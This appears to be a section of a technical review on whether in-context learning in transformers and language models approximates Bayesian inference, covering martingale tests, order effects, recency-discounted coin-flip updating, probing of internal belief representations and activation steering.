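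The interpretation holds only if the network's predictions converge as the simulation continues. Exact exchangeability or the martingale property is sufficient, but a network that violates both may still qualify if its predictions drift less and less. One sufficient condition is that the expected drift, summed over all future steps, is finite. A drift of 0.001 at every step adds up to 0.45 over 450 steps and keeps growing, while a drift of 0.1/t² at step t never adds up to more than 0.17. A failed martingale test therefore doesn't rule out the method by itself. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN, a transformer that predicts tabular data, departs from a related condition, yet the intervals they obtained by simulation contained the true values at about the intended rate. The known guarantee for Markov chains is stricter. It requires that a sequence's probability depend only on its first token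 and transition counts, and that every state keep recurring.

Nobody has a practical way to check these conditions for a trained transformer. When the recovered distribution matches a known posterior, the match is evidence enough. But when a network trained on a list of eight weight vectors was tested on regression contexts from outside that list, the recovered distribution matched neither the posterior over the list nor the ridge posterior. Either the network's posterior differs from both on such contexts, or its simulated sequences don't define a posterior at all, and the simulation alone isn't enough to determine which.

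## Pretrained language models: coin flips, topics and order effects

A pretrained language model can also predict the next coin flip from earlier flips in its prompt. But because it was trained on text rather than on flips of coins with a known distribution of biases, its prior is unknown, and so is the exact posterior predictive. A list of flips on a web page might come from a real coin, from a person typing what looks random, or from a story in which someone swaps the coin. Every reordering of the flips is equally probable only in the first case. Researchers either test properties that hold under any prior over fixed coins, or assume a simple prior and measure how far the model's predictions are from those it implies.

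### Martingale tests on language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) took the first approach. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the martingale property, which the bandit transformers also lacked. Newer models have since replaced all of these language models. The data were coin flips, Gaussian draws with an unknown mean, and short patient records in which a symptom raises the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7.

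For coins, they gave the model 50 flips, had it generate many continuations, and ran two checks. The average outcome should be the same at the end of a continuation as at the start. The correlation between two simulated flips should not depend on how far apart they are, because the flips are correlated only through uncertainty about the coin's bias. The acceptable range for each check came from a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. The choice of prior made little difference. In one setting, using a Beta(1,11) prior instead changed the range by only about 0.0001.

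Over 25 simulated flips, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left it more often. On Gaussian data, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly left the range within 50 simulated values, and on the patient records both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

The researchers acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of doing something unrelated to the coin, such as starting a new paragraph, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers therefore put more weight on short continuations and removed outliers.

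A third check, like predictive Monte Carlo, uses how much the share of heads varies across simulated continuations. This spread should shrink as the prompt gets longer. For a fair coin, it shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results are evidence against exact inference about a fixed coin, whatever the prior over its bias, but not against Bayesian inference over all the ways a list of flips might have been produced. A model that gives some probability to a person having made up the list should fail these tests even if it predicts its training text perfectly, because people alternate heads and tails too often.

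### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models react to the order of exchangeable examples, but argue that the important question is how much this increases log loss. If two orderings of the same flips give predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 when the Bayesian answer is 0.6, each prediction has a slightly higher expected log loss than the Bayesian one, but their average is exactly right. In general, the average divergence of single orderings from the Bayesian prediction equals the divergence of the averaged prediction plus a non-negative term due to order sensitivity.

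This identity holds for any predictor, good or bad, so the averaged prediction still has to be measured. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sequences of random symbols and compared its averaged predictions with a Bayesian predictor that adds ½ to each count. The table gives the divergence in bits:

| Symbols in the context | Two possible symbols | Four possible symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
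| 16 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

For single orderings of 256 symbols, the divergence was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 with four. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the order of the symbols. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures measure the divergence in opposite directions.

Short contexts best distinguish the Bayesian predictor from the raw frequencies, because the two nearly coincide after 256 symbols. After four symbols, the model's averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols no probability. The model was about as close to the add-one rule for a uniform prior as to the Bayesian predictor. So the model smooths its counts, but the data barely constrain which prior the smoothing corresponds to.

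To find the source of the order effects, the researchers restarted the position numbering at each example without changing the weights or the text. This reduced the variance of the predictions across orderings about 21-fold. But the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636, so making the model less sensitive to order did not improve its predictions.

They also trained small transformers on coin flips with different position encodings. Without an encoding, predictions did not depend on order, as the design guarantees. With an encoding, the variance of their predictions across orderings was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, compared with about 0.005 in Qwen2.5-7B. Position encoding makes order effects possible but does not determine their size. The small transformers trained only on exchangeable data and learned to ignore position almost completely, whereas a language model learns from text, where order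 usually matters.

Averaging also leaves part of the original objection unanswered. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) also averages over shuffled contexts to reduce order effects, but needs a separate constraint to approximate a form of the martingale property. Even if averaging makes a model's predictions close to Bayesian at each step, they could still drift over a long simulation.

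Chlon and colleagues found a similar pattern in regression. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of digits related by a noisy line and scored its prediction of the next digit. The divergence of its predictions from the Bayesian predictive distribution fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100. In 95% of contexts with four pairs, its predictions were closer to the Bayesian distribution than to one built on the least-squares line alone. The Bayesian distribution is the wider of the two, however, so this comparison favours any vague predictor. The model's predictions were also more spread out for the queries where the Bayesian ones were, which is better evidence. The correlation was 0.57 after four pairs and 0.74 after 16.

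### Starting bias and discounted flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and a separate family of up to 12 billion to measure the effect of size. Every model favoured heads when asked for a flip with no earlier flips in the prompt. Telling the model the coin's bias in words barely helped. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias, and instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, mainly for coins that always land the same way.

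Examples worked better than descriptions. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, but some error remained even with 100. Larger models did not update better.

To study the updating itself, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changes from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They fitted a variant of Bayesian updating that multiplies the counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

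heads ← γ · heads + 1 if the flip is heads, and γ · heads otherwise

The count of tails follows the same rule, and the predicted probability of heads is heads/(heads + tails). Both counts start at their prior values. If γ = 1, this is the standard Beta update. If γ is smaller, a flip seen k steps ago has weight γᵏ, and the weights of all past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ).

| Model | Fitted γ | Maximum total weight, in flips |
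|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models perform local Bayesian updates and that instruction tuning generally shortens their memory. In the table, instruction tuning shortens memory for Gemma and Llama but lengthens it for Mistral.

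### A recency-weighted count

Discounting changes the sufficient statistic from the numbers of heads and flips to counts weighted by recency. With γ = 0.5 and a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 0.22 after heads, heads, tails, tails and 0.78 after tails, tails, heads, heads. Ordinary updating gives 0.5 for both. A probe for the plain head count would therefore target the wrong quantity in a model that discounts.

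A discounting model fails the reordering test but passes the martingale test. In the first sequence, the weighted counts are 0.4375 for heads and 1.5625 for tails, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.22. Another head would raise it to 0.61, and another tail would lower it to 0.11. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, 0.22 and 0.78, these two predictions average to 0.22, and the same holds for any γ. Discounting therefore can't explain the drift that Falck and colleagues observed. It could contribute to the slow decline in uncertainty, because a model that effectively retains eight flips gains little from a prompt of 50 flips.

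Discounting older flips can also be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, because someone who thinks the coin may change should trust recent flips more. In these sequences the coin does change, so the fitted values don't show how much the models discount when the bias is constant. Chlon and colleagues' results suggest that the discount can be much weaker. If recency weighting accounted for the whole 0.020-bit gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the Bayesian predictor after 256 symbols, γ would be roughly 0.94, higher than any value in the table. The models and prompts differ, so a direct test would fit γ to the same model on both constant and changing coins.

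The wording of the task matters too. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models one flip per conversational turn and asked them to predict the next. Smaller models adjusted too little, while larger ones often adjusted too much, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was moderate. Discounting wouldn't explain these extreme predictions, because it makes predictions noisier but doesn't push them towards the extremes on average. One possible cause is the question itself, since if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single answer to "predict the next flip" is always heads. The Qwen2.5 models that Chlon and colleagues tested on bare sequences came much closer to the Bayesian probabilities.

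Smaller models in *BayesBench* also gave visibly different predictions when all the flips arrived in one prompt instead of turn by turn. The flips are the same in both formats, so the head and tail counts alone don't determine these models' output.

### Topics in document embeddings

These tests examine only predictions, except for a check by Gupta and colleagues, who found that the amount of attention a model gave to a group of flips was unrelated to the quality of its estimate. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), an early study of internal representation, looks for the topics of a document. Its reference is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. For example, "storm" and "hurricane" might be common in a weather topic, and "team" and "league" in a sports topic.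 LDA ignores word order, so once the topics are known, a document's word counts are sufficient for its mixture.

The researchers first trained a small transformer on artificial 100-word documents generated from five topics. A linear probe on its embeddings identified the main topic of 82.8% of documents in the easiest setting, compared with 87% for LDA. But a probe trained together with simple word vectors, without any transformer, reached 85.8%. Topic information is largely a sum of contributions from individual words, so a probe can recover it even if the network has inferred nothing.

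To address this, the researchers tested each transformer on documents from topic models it had not trained on. Probes did much worse on these documents, which suggests that training had organised the embeddings around the original topics.

For natural text, they fitted LDA with 20 topics to Wikipedia articles and to newsgroup posts, then trained probes to reproduce its topic mixtures. The table gives the share of documents for which the probe and LDA agreed on the main topic:

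| Model | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 27.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 87.3% |

Training clearly adds topic information, but the untrained network shows how much comes from the words alone. The test also favors the model, because the probe could use either one token's embedding or the average over the whole document, whichever worked better. Averaging already does much of the pooling that a sufficient statistic requires. *Deep de Finetti* therefore shows that trained embeddings contain a good deal of what LDA infers, but it did not test whether changing the embeddings would change the model's predictions accordingly.

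### Counts and beliefs inside current models

Chlon and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could recover the sufficient statistic for coin flips, the number of ones and the sequence length, from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered both with a joint R² of 0.9998. For the frequency of ones, R² was only 0.90 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The models may represent the count and the length separately, since a linear probe can't compute their ratio. But as with the small transformers, the probe could also get the count by adding up traces of the individual flips.

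The researchers then ran Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of prompts with different counts and copied part of the activations from one run to the other. Copying four directions at layer 24 moved the output 88% of the way to the other prompt's, almost as far as copying the whole vector. Random directions had no such effect. The four directions therefore affect the prediction, but at layer 24 of 28 they may carry the finished prediction instead of the count. The researchers also ran this test at layer 12, where the distinction would be clearer, but report results only for layers 24 and 26.

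*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a language model lists of integers drawn from a distribution and found that its activations lie on smooth, curved surfaces, arranged by the mean and standard deviation the model infers. The curvature makes the activations harder to probe and edit, because a straight line between the activations for two means can leave the surface.

Hidden Markov models provide tests in which the belief differs from a simple count. Balcells and colleagues decoded and steered such beliefs in six open models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also decoded the exact belief, then compared several approximate algorithms by patching the quantities each would compute. Beliefs from a soft n-gram method, which is similar to the soft matching in small transformers, affected the output more than those from bigram counts or a spectral method. The model also predicted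 better where these patches had a stronger effect.

The small model OLMo-2-1B was an exception. A probe decoded the belief well, but patching failed even when the researchers replaced the whole residual vector. The later layers presumably used information from other positions, so the belief decoded at the edited position was a by-product.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives another example, using models that recommend options to a user and revise their recommendations after feedback. The researchers blended a chosen belief into the activations at the feedback token and the next 32 tokens, across eight layers. When they edited layers 18 to 25, the models' recommendations matched the Bayesian ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A patch that changed nothing would score about 0.5 if the unpatched recommendations were right.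 Above those layers, the belief could still be decoded, but editing it no longer worked.

The researchers think the need for such a large edit suggests that the model may not carry a posterior from one piece of feedback to the next. It could instead gather all the evidence from the context at once, in which case an edited belief at one position would compete with the original evidence elsewhere. Small transformers also gather evidence from their context this way when they predict coin flips or Markov chains.

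### Steering and evidence on one scale

If a model's prediction depends on log posterior odds, then evidence from examples and an edit to the activations should add up. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests this on questions about attitudes, where every example in the prompt answers yes or no as a certain persona would. The researchers also built a steering vector, the difference between average activations for persona-consistent and other answers, and added it with strength m. Their formula for the log-odds that the model answers as the persona would is

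log-odds = b + a·m + c·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b stands for the prior odds, and a, c and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. For illustration, let b = −4, c = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes the more likely one after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers this to nine examples, and steering that adds 2 lowers it to four.

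In Llama-3.1-8B, this formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted number of examples at which the persona takes over correlated at 0.97 with the observed number. The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and they report similar results on a task where the model has to learn swapped sentiment labels.

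The additive pattern is the most informative part because it suggests that steering doesn't make the model weigh each example more heavily. If it did, the effect on the log-odds would grow with the number of examples, and the formula would fit poorly. The researchers interpret steering as a change in the prior, but a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect.

The exponent is harder to reconcile with exact inference. Independent examples of equal strength should add equal amounts to the log-odds, which requires α = 0. With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds only a twentieth as much as the first. Unlike the recency discount, this makes an example's weight depend on how many examples there are. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because every example supports the same persona and their order hardly matters. A prompt with mixed examples would show whether the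 model tracks a plain count, a recency-weighted count or something else.

This is partly evidence about internal representation, because a single direction controls the log-odds over a certain range, but it does not yet show that examples act through that direction. The account suggests that they should, but when the researchers scaled the steering vectors to equal length, those computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than those from a single question. Steering also usually worked in only one or a few layers, had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and broke down at high strengths. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so it is more informative about how evidence accumulates overall than about what the model computes from any one context.
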